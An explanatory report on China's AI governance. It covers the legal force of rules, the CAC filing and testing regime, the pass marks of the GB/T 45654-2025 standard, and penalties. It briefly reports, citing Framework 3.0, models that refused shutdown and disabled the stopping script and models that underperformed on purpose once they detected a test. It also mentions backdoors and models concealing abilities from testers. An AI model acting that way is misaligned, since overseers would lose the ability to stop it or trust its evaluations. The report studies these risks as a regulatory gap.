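# Enforcement of written safety rules for foundation models in China

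## The rules, their legal force and the bodies that enforce them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. The same model may draft contracts for a law office, sort complaints for a bank and run a public chatbot. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent all build foundation models in China. Since 2022 the Chinese government has written many rules for these models, covering what a service may generate, what its provider must assess and report before release, and how users can recognise AI-generated material. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of most of these rules and does much of the enforcement.

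China has no general AI statute. Officials write a separate, narrow rule for each technology, a method that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, calls "small-incision" legislation. The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023 and the final text just three months later, whereas a statute can take years. The method has also left companies with many documents that differ greatly in legal force. A claim that "China requires developers to do this" may refer to a law, a recommendation or a passage in a policy paper.

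### Degrees of legal force

Legal 500 sorts the documents into three layers: framework legislation, administrative measures and technical standards. An account of enforcement needs finer categories, because officials may be able to punish someone under one document but not under another in the same layer.

Statutes, passed by the National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee, rank highest. The three that matter most for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. None was written for AI, and they apply to an AI system mainly where it handles personal information, important data or network security. Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. One of these, on protecting minors online, is part of the legal basis for the 2026 rules on companion chatbots (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*,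 2026, Japanese translation by a law firm).

Most of the binding AI rules are departmental regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries issue them by numbered order, often jointly. The best known is Order No. 15, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, 2023). A departmental regulation binds companies but relies on statutes for most of its penalties. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the authorities punish violations according to the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes. Where those statutes have no applicable provision, the authorities apply the regulation's own milder sanctions.

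Ministries can also issue rules by notice. Chinese lawyers call such a text a normative document, and under the Administrative Penalty Law it cannot create a penalty. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, describes China's AI rules as a mixture of departmental regulations and normative documents. The labelling measures of 2025 and the ethics review measures of 2026 both came out by notice. It is easy to mistake them for regulations because their wording is as strict and most guides list the two together.

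National standards with the code GB are mandatory, while those with the code GB/T are recommended. A company does not break the law merely by departing from a recommended standard. According to Legal 500, Chinese authorities issued 27 AI-related national standards in 2025.

Nothing lower in the hierarchy binds companies. Ministries use policy opinions to set out what they want and to guide the officials below them. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, publishes frameworks and practice guides. The law firm Morrison Foerster classes the practice guides as implementation advice rather than regulation. Voluntary pledges are weaker still. Leading Chinese developers signed AI safety commitments through an industry alliance in late 2024, but no agency can fine a signatory for breaking them unless the same conduct also breaks a binding rule.

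### The main instruments

| Instrument | Legal force | Issuer | Date | Scope and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Statute | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | In force 1 January 2026 | Networks in general; a new Article 20 commits the state to support AI and supervise its risks |
| Algorithm rules | Departmental regulation | CAC with other departments | In force 1 March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information for users; filing, and a switch to turn personalisation off |
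| Deep synthesis rules | Departmental regulation | CAC with other departments | In force 10 January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video; identity checks on users, labels on material that could mislead |
| Interim Measures | Departmental regulation | CAC and six other bodies | In force 15 August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public in China; lawful training data, content controls, filing |
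| Companion chatbot measures | Departmental regulation | CAC and four other bodies | Issued 10 April 2026, in force 15 July 2026 | Services that simulate a personality and keep up emotional interaction; safeguards against dependence, no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| Labelling measures | Normative document, with mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 | CAC with other departments | In force 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content online; visible labels and hidden markers in the file |
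| AI ethics review measures (trial) | Normative document | Industry ministry and other departments | Spring 2026 | AI research and development; review by an ethics committee, with outside experts for high-risk work |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration | Issued 25 April 2025, in force 1 November 2025 | Generative AI services; basic safety requirements for training data, models and operation |
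| Opinions on AI agents | Policy opinion | CAC, planning commission, industry ministry | Issued 8 May 2026 | AI agents; goals for safety and for use in 19 kinds of setting |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Non-binding framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | Published 14 September 2026 | All AI; a catalogue of risks with suggested countermeasures |

Sources disagree about the date of the ethics review measures. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, say the measures were issued and took effect on 2 April 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* gives 3 April as the date of issue, and Legal 500 puts the start in March. The ministries may have signed the text in March and published it in early April, which would explain the different dates.

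The Interim Measures matter most for foundation models, but they regulate services offered to the public rather than the models themselves. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public inside China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The drafters added this exemption after public comment on the April 2023 draft. The term "foundation model" appears only in Article 7, which requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and run it internally for a year without any duties under the Measures. Its duties begin when it opens a chatbot to the public. A company that sells access to other firms through a programming interface may still be covered, because Article 22 counts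 this as providing a service and, according to DLA Piper, "public" is interpreted very widely.

Within that scope, Article 17 requires filing, the procedure by which a service submits its safety assessment before release, only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This means roughly that they can shape what people think or move them to act together. The drafters took the phrase from the earlier internet rules, and the algorithm and deep synthesis rules use the same trigger. The condition reflects the drafters' worry about influence on public opinion and collective action. A model's skill at biology or hacking is not part of the test.

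The companion chatbot measures define their scope differently, by the kind of relationship a service offers. They exclude customer service bots and other tools without continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The ethics review measures apply earlier than any of the service rules, during research and development. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews most projects, but outside experts may have to review systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a strong effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI where safety is at stake.

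Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking AI provision in China, but it contains the least to enforce. It directs the state to support innovation while strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in it, and it is hard to see how a company could violate it. Its main use is as a basis for later regulations by ministries.

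The opinions on agents are similar in character but rank much lower. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the document as part of the government's "AI plus" programme to bring AI into the wider economy. Safety is one of the document's four main areas, along with technical foundations, applications and the innovation ecosystem.

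### Who enforces what

China has no agency devoted solely to AI. Under Article 16 of the Interim Measures, eight kinds of department, including those for cyberspace, education and broadcasting, supervise generative AI within their existing powers.

The CAC is the leading enforcement body. It runs the filing system, coordinates enforcement against online services and leads the nationwide campaigns, while provincial and city cyberspace offices handle much of the daily contact with companies. Article 19 empowers the competent departments to inspect providers. A provider must explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must give technical help on request. If a service offered in China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies block it by technical means.

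The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) helps write standards and issued the ethics review measures with other departments. It is also responsible for growing the AI industry, which gives it reason to keep duties light. The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, handle fraud, deepfake offences and other crime, often jointly with the CAC. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles unfair algorithmic pricing and false advertising, and according to Legal 500 it has recently acted against businesses that misused the names of well-known AI products. Health, drug and financial regulators oversee AI in their own fields.

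This division follows older mandates and works best for harms those mandates already cover. For example, a fake celebrity advertisement could concern the internet regulator (the CAC), the market regulator and the police. But if any agency is responsible for a model that conceals its abilities from testers, it is the CAC.

Courts offer another route. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion of 24 provisions on AI disputes, summarised in Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. It instructs judges to apply existing law, under which liability normally requires fault. A provider may have to pay if it ignores a valid notice that its system's output violates someone's reputation or privacy. The opinion therefore gives injured people a claim but does little about dangers that have not yet injured anyone.

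### How a recommendation reaches the inspector

The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 has no binding force, but it can still govern what providers do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires certain providers to carry out a safety assessment, and the standard sets out what the assessment should contain, which Article 17 does not. DLA Piper lists the standard as guidance and notes that it also covers how to prepare a filing. Officials need something to compare a filing with, and the standard is readily available. A provider may in principle show by other means that its service is safe, but few companies will want to try, because they would have to persuade an official who can delay the launch. Morrison Foerster's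 *AI Trends For 2026* describes Chinese AI governance as driven by standards.

The Framework has less force, because no approval step depends on it. TC260 wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states its aim as building "practical consensus" on preventing and managing risks. Two days after publication, the website 华侨网 carried a Chinese television interview about it, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), in which Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed how a document that is not mandatory could change what companies do. Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold against a company, and added that firms that follow it will earn more trust from customers. This is a scholar's account of how regulators could use the Framework, not evidence that they have used it in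 an inspection.

An official who finds that a company has ignored the Framework needs an article in a binding text before imposing a penalty. If that article is vague, as with the duty in Article 4 to take "effective measures" against discrimination, the official can use the Framework or a GB/T standard to interpret it. If no such article exists, the company has broken no binding rule. The official can still advise and warn it, and a company that depends on its regulator's goodwill may well listen.

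Non-binding texts can also develop into more formal ones. TC260 issued a voluntary guide on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023. The CAC published a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard on the same subject in September 2024, and the final versions of both took effect a year later. GB/T 45654-2025 likewise grew out of a 2024 TC260 technical document. Companies therefore have some reason to treat a non-binding text as early notice of possible requirements, though nothing obliges the ministries to give it a higher status.

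### The status of a general AI law

China has no general AI statute. Legal 500 and DLA Piper find none among the instruments in force, the Supreme People's Court noted the absence of one in September 2026, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (4 November 2026) reports that China still has no unified national AI law. Some online guides describe a Chinese "AI Safety Law" of 2025, which does not exist. The mistake may come from a garbled account of the Cybersecurity Law amendment, which lawmakers passed that year.

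The government has published no official draft of an AI law, and its plans for one have changed repeatedly. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. In its 2025 plan, the State Council replaced this with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the sound development of AI, as the law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. In May 2026 the State Council made a firmer commitment to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*, an article in the South China Morning Post, took this as the first confirmation that a comprehensive law was on the way. The 2023 and 2024 plans had already included an AI law, so the word "comprehensive" was mostly what was new. The Standing Committee's own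 plan for 2026 is more guarded, with the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, again promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation.

Scholars have drafted proposals for an AI law, but none has legal effect. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which would create a dedicated regulator, set separate obligations for foundation models and require licences for high-risk activities. A group around China University of Political Science and Law wrote another draft, which circulates in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. A Zhejiang University version followed in October 2026.

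How much the lack of a statute matters is debatable. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), defends the current approach because uses of AI differ so much that separate rules fit them better, and an early general law could end up as a set of empty principles. Yet Zhi also wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment moved from departmental regulations to a higher legal level, to give them more authority and make them work better. The filing system, which is the main check that public chatbots must pass, rests on rules that ministries wrote for themselves.

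### Three meanings of "gap"

People who say China has strict AI rules but weak enforcement may mean any of three different failures, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest gap between the rules and their enforcement is a binding duty that nobody enforces. Article 10 of the Interim Measures, for instance, obliges providers to take effective measures against minors' over-reliance on generative AI. There would be a gap if a popular service took no such measures and no authority acted. This is hard to prove from outside, because a lack of published penalties may mean that officials are ignoring violations, that companies are complying, or that the CAC settled the matter in a private talk.

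A duty can also be enforced only on paper. Suppose a provider writes the required assessment and the authorities accept it. If the provider then changes the model and nobody checks how the new version behaves, the paperwork is still in order but the public is no safer. Detecting this requires testing the service people use, because counting filings would not reveal it.

The remaining kind of gap arises when officials or their advisers name a risk in guidance but attach no duty to it. Framework 3.0 describes models that refused an order to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them, and others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. The Interim Measures contain no article on either behaviour, so they give inspectors no rule on these behaviours to enforce.

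Cases do not always fit under one heading. For example, the ethics review measures list controllability among the points a review should examine, so a risk covered only by guidance in the Framework becomes, for some projects, one that a committee must consider. Whether that duty is enforced only on paper depends on whether the committee's opinion ever changes the model. The headings still matter because the remedies differ. More inspectors would help where a duty is not enforced, and better testing would help where it is enforced only on paper, while a risk that no duty covers needs a new rule.

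## Filing and testing before a model is released

Filing is the only routine chance Chinese officials have to examine a generative AI service before the public uses it. Its legal basis, Article 17 of the Interim Measures, is a single sentence. In AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 17 does not mention officials testing the model or a need for their consent before launch, but the CAC introduced both in practice.

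### Which services have to file

The phrase in Article 17 about public opinion and social mobilisation dates from 2018. Under the rules translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), from Stanford University's DigiChina, it covers forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives people a channel for voicing opinions or could incite the public to specific activities. The same rules set the pattern for the assessment, in which a provider assesses its own service or hires an outside body, and reports before launch if the service is new. Officials then review the report on paper and visit the company if they see a need.

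A chatbot that answers one person at a time fits the 2018 list poorly, but officials read the phrase broadly. In late 2023, L-squared's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported one law firm's experience that a comment or publishing function could be enough for the phrase to apply. Bit Wise's later ChinaTalk article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It concluded that the full procedure generally applied to every public-facing chatbot or image generator, whether people used it through a chat window or a programming interface.

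Han Kun (2023) advised that a developer that sells only to other companies is probably still serving the public if a client uses its model in, say, a customer service bot open to anyone. A firm that builds another company's model into its own product may also be a provider, and a beta test may count as a public service once it has enough users. The early lists support the advice on business clients, since L-squared found that 50 of the 151 deep synthesis algorithms that companies registered in June and August 2023 were aimed at business customers.

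### Algorithm filing and generative AI filing

A company with a new chatbot usually has to file twice. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement.

The older procedure, algorithm filing, comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A provider has ten working days after starting a service to report what the service does, what type of algorithm it uses and how the company assessed it. The Guangzhou city government's filing guide lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing was relatively easy and largely a formality.

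The second procedure, generative AI filing, is much harder. The CAC developed it without a separate regulation, and Article 17 refers only to the algorithm filing of 2022. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The company applies through the cyberspace office of its province. It submits a self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its data annotators followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials can try the service before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company tunes the model and submits it for testing again, sometimes several times. Some of the lawyers had heard that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gives this testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not learn which ones. The provincial office sends the file to the national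 CAC, and a service that passes receives a number on the CAC's public list. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial officials run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents. Practice may vary by province.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies give the CAC accounts and access through a programming interface, but historically have not had to hand over the weights, the trained parameters of the model. Without the weights, officials can see how the model answers their questions but cannot inspect its internal workings or retrain it to uncover hidden behavior.

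A company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again rather than formally failing, and some may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the models that pass, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate or tell how often the review changed a model.

### Registration of applications

If an application directly calls a model already on the list, its provider can register the application with the local cyberspace office without a review by the national CAC. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a company that sells compliance services, this option is often open to products that add prompt templates or document search to a filed model without changing its weights. Applications that call an overseas model with no Chinese filing generally do not qualify.

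This puts pressure on companies to build on Chinese models. The October 2023 draft of TC260's safety requirements would have barred providers from using any foundation model that had not passed the domestic procedure, as L-squared noted. The 2025 national standard has no such ban, but a developer who uses a foreign model still loses the quick route, which may be enough to make a Chinese model the preferred choice.

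Foreign companies can wait a long time for approval. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions on Apple's phones, had been unavailable in mainland China since 2024 because it lacked regulatory approval. United Daily News's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* (2026) reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for it on 8 July 2026, and that Alibaba's Qwen models would supply some of its abilities. Apple still had to complete further steps before it could switch the functions on.

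### The tests in the national standard

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Officials judge filings against a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which they use in place of TC260's February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. In the preface, the State Administration for Market Regulation lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax among the organisations that drafted the standard, so developers helped set the requirements for their own models.

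The standard names 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", among them incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
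- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance, namely grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user

Testing begins with the training data. A provider samples each source before collecting from it and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. It samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data, and an assessor checks the result by hand and with software.

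To test the model's answers, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums come to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on political content or discrimination, and the provider decides how to divide the remaining 870. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and grade the answers by hand. They also grade at least 1,000 answers with software.

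A model could do well on these questions by refusing to answer almost anything, so the standard adds two refusal tests. The first uses questions the model should refuse, and the second uses questions it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health, so a model that refused every political question would fail that test.

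| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content, checked by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
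| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark is stricter than it looks because the standard applies it to the model's raw output. A finished service adds filters that catch some of the bad answers before users see them. But the standard sets no pass mark for the filtered service, which is the figure that would matter most to a user.

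Many of the other items are checks on paperwork. To pass the accuracy item, for instance, a provider needs technical documents that describe measures for improving accuracy, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy. A few items are optional, such as telling users which foundation model a service runs on.

### What a pass shows

A model that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the bank will fail about 80 of 1,000 questions drawn at random, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. The pass mark allows 100 failures, which is more than two standard deviations above the expected number, so the model passes about 99% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 12% passes only about 3% of the time, and one at exactly 10% has roughly an even chance. A sample of this size is therefore good for determining whether a model is above or below the mark.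 The weakness is the mark itself, because a model that gives a bad answer to one question in twelve is almost certain to pass.

The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a model should fail less often in ordinary use. But the 90% threshold applies to the average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for each risk. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions and 20 of them concern danger to someone's physical or mental health. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point.

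Engineers who need assurance about rare failures use a stricter calculation. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if a model answers 1,000 questions without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If a model barely passes the Chinese test with 100 failures, the tester can say only that its rate is below about 12%. That may be tolerable when a failure is an occasional biased answer and the model is backed by filters. If one failure could cause a disaster, even 1,000 answers without a failure are too little evidence, because showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts takes about 300,000 consecutive tests without one.

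Both calculations hold only for questions like those in the test. They do not cover a conversation that runs for hours, a task in which the model operates other software, or a user who has found a trick that the test writers did not think of. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes to the form of the request. A further problem with the Chinese test is that the provider writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and does not require a separate bank for the final assessment, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same questions.

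Levy and Perl argue that no major regime, China's included, has defined acceptable risk in numbers. That is fair for the three Chinese regulations they examine, but GB/T 45654-2025 does set numerical pass marks. The standard lacks the rest of their proposal, in which an authority would publish an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, then have the system tested against both. The certificate would cover only that range. Language models pose a particular problem for this method, because when testers introduce random typing errors, the results often violate a statistical assumption behind the formal guarantee.

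A pass also applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test, and developers update their models constantly. The 2023 draft would have had providers repeat the assessment and register again after every important update. The final standard instead calls for an in-house assessment, and assessors are to check for a record of it. CSET's translators doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they release new versions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gives some support to that doubt. It records a change to the filing of only one service in two months, when more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Perhaps most updates do not count as changes that a provider has to report, but in any case the public list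 does not track the versions that people are using.

### From launch delays towards registration

In 2023 the procedure delayed products. Sheehan recalls companies holding new models for three to six months while regulators finished the Interim Measures and worked through the first approvals, which were "essentially licenses at the time". L-squared cites a news report that registration could take two to three months, with one employee in contact with regulators almost three times a week. An employee handling the process at a Beijing software company told L-squared that the regulators were still not clear about what they wanted. Large firms had the staff to handle the process. By L-squared's rough count, they made up 40% of the companies on the June and August 2023 lists, more than any other size of firm.

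Scholars disagreed about whether the system amounted to registration or licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan thought the system was closer to licensing because regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. The 2024 interviews supported Sheehan's description, since officials got access before launch and could keep a service offline. But the CAC was already struggling with the number of applications. One lawyer had heard that it might reserve the thorough review for high-risk models, and in August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce costs for companies.

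The number of filings has since grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 by August 2024. The table's totals for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Later counts come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its follow-up for March and April; from the business news outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026); and from the CAC's November notice.

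| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC accepted 497 filings, more than in the whole of 2025. Registrations grew faster and overtook new filings in the summer. Only one of the services filed in September and October was a companion chatbot, although the measures for such services had been in force since July.

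These totals cannot show what share of Chinese models has gone through the procedure. *陸AI大模型突破1500個居全球第一 用戶逾6億人...普及率42.8％* (魏, 2026) gives an official figure of more than 1,500 large models in early 2026, about twice the number of filed services at the time. But the CAC counts services, one model can support several of them, and many models are never offered to the public. Of the 305 Chinese models that the news outlet 36kr counted in May 2024, only about 45% had completed a filing. However, 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them online.

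By July 2026 Sheehan thought that the early licences had become more like registration. The filing counts fit this view, since the CAC accepted more than two filings a day in September and October. It seems unlikely that each one went through the repeated rounds of testing and tuning that lawyers described in 2024. However, more staff or better-prepared applicants could explain part of the increase, and the CAC has not published how long a review takes.

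Sheehan still calls the system "a burdensome compliance regime", and the standard's requirements support that description. A company that files has to write at least 3,000 test questions across the three banks and update them every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their hours on political and social content. Alibaba can easily handle this work, but it is a heavy burden for a start-up with ten employees, which is probably one reason why so many companies now register an application on another company's filed model.

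It is less certain that the wait has become shorter. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor with its own guide to the process, estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration. If that is right, a newcomer waits about as long as in 2023. But vendors have an interest in making the process look difficult, and this one gives no data for its estimate. The procedure now seems to require mostly preparation from companies, with little risk that officials will block an established domestic developer for long. Officials still have the power to do so, and because the rule depends on how they apply it, they could tighten it again without changing its text.

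### What the tests leave out and who never takes them

The standard requires providers to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and to monitor for users who try to manipulate the model through malicious inputs. These checks protect the service from attackers, but they don't measure whether the model could help an attacker break into a hospital's network. The tests also don't cover help with biological weapons, resistance to shutdown or deliberate underperformance during an evaluation. A question about explosives could come up under terrorism or violence, but the assessor would grade only whether the answer was acceptable and would learn little about what the model can do.

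Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing procedure once it takes the threat seriously, and mentions that the developer MiniMax had just had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. Adding the tests would be fairly easy because companies already submit test results before release and officials have accounts to test with. The CAC would mainly need new questions and people who can judge the answers.

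Extra tests would not cover models that are never submitted for filing. L-squared heard of start-ups and large firms that use the internal-use exemption to build their own tools on foreign open models. Filing also does little about model weights that someone has already downloaded.

Other providers avoid the regulator's notice. Under the deep synthesis rules, app stores have to check that an app has completed its algorithm filing before they list it, so the stores also help enforce the filing requirement. A small company can avoid that check by finding its customers elsewhere. L-squared pointed out that such a company has a reason not to grow, because more users would draw the regulator's attention.

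## Inspections, campaigns and penalties after release

After a service opens to the public, its provider has the first responsibility for policing it. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, delete it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires the provider to run a complaints channel, and Article 18, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, lets users complain directly to the authorities. Officials also carry out inspections, and they launched nationwide campaigns against AI misuse in spring 2025 and spring 2026.

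### How officials find a violation

In June 2026 the CAC's national reporting centre opened a section for complaints about AI applications, according to the news site gmt8press. Jiangsu province opened its own reporting window. During the 2025 campaign, the platforms Xiaohongshu and Bilibili added channels for reporting harmful AI content.

The authorities also tell platforms to search their own services. The law firm Merits & Tree, in its *人工智能月刊* for July 2026, summarises a CAC statement on how the provinces did this. Beijing combined platform self-checks with routine patrols, technical screening and the follow-up of leads. Zhejiang looked more closely at developers, checking how well their models filter content, whether their training data is safe and whether anyone has poisoned it with false material. The app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also rechecked apps they had already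 listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Self-checks probably produce most of the large removal totals, because platforms risk a fine if they leave a doubtful post up and lose little by deleting it.

Inspections of developers are less visible. The police carry out their own inspections in addition to those that Article 19 allows. In November 2025 the Ministry of Public Security published draft rules on police inspections of cyberspace. The law firm Cooley read the draft as part of a push for stricter enforcement of the data and cybersecurity statutes. In 2026 the ministry's cybersecurity bureau inspected registered models and services across the country.

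A special campaign combines these methods for a few months. The CAC names the violations it is targeting, local offices and platforms search for them, and the CAC publishes totals at the end of each phase. AI is one of the newer subjects of these campaigns, which are called "Clear and Bright" (Qinglang). China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes them as a regular tool of internet control.

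### From a summons to a closure

Officials often begin with a summons, a meeting at which they tell the operator what is wrong and what they expect. They may also issue a formal warning and order the operator to fix the problem by a deadline. The heavier penalties are fines, suspension of the service, and closure of the website or app. The sequence is not fixed. In July 2024, Chongqing's cyberspace office found two websites offering generative AI without a safety assessment or filing, summoned the operators and ordered them to stop the service, according to a review of 2025 on the legal site Mondaq.

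The Interim Measures set no fines and rely on the statutes for them. Where no statute has a suitable provision, Article 21 lets the authorities warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the violation. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The police handle breaches of public security, and the criminal courts handle crimes.

Many of the penalty amounts therefore come from the Cybersecurity Law. Two penalty scales in the amended version, in force since January 2026, matter most for AI services. The amounts below are from Hogan Lovells' *Key updates on the amended cybersecurity law of China*.

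| Severity | Failure to protect network security | Failure to stop prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | Order to rectify, warning, fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan | Order to rectify, warning, public notice, fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Refusal to rectify, or a more serious case | 50,000–500,000 yuan; responsible staff 10,000–100,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan; responsible staff 50,000–200,000 yuan; possible suspension, closure of the website or app, loss of licence |
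| Serious consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million yuan; responsible staff 50,000–200,000 yuan | No separate tier |
| Gravest consequences | 2–10 million yuan; responsible staff 200,000–1 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan; responsible staff 200,000–1 million yuan; possible suspension, closure, loss of licence |

The highest tier of penalties for security violations applies only when something like the collapse of critical infrastructure occurs. For other network operators, the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 2 million yuan, about US$286,000.

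Besides changing the size of fines, the amendment lets officials impose them straight away. Under the old law, officials could fine an operator over prohibited content only if it refused to correct the problem or the case was serious, and for most security failures they had to show refusal or harm. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* describes the change as a risk even for first-time offenders. Officials can now also close apps, not only websites.

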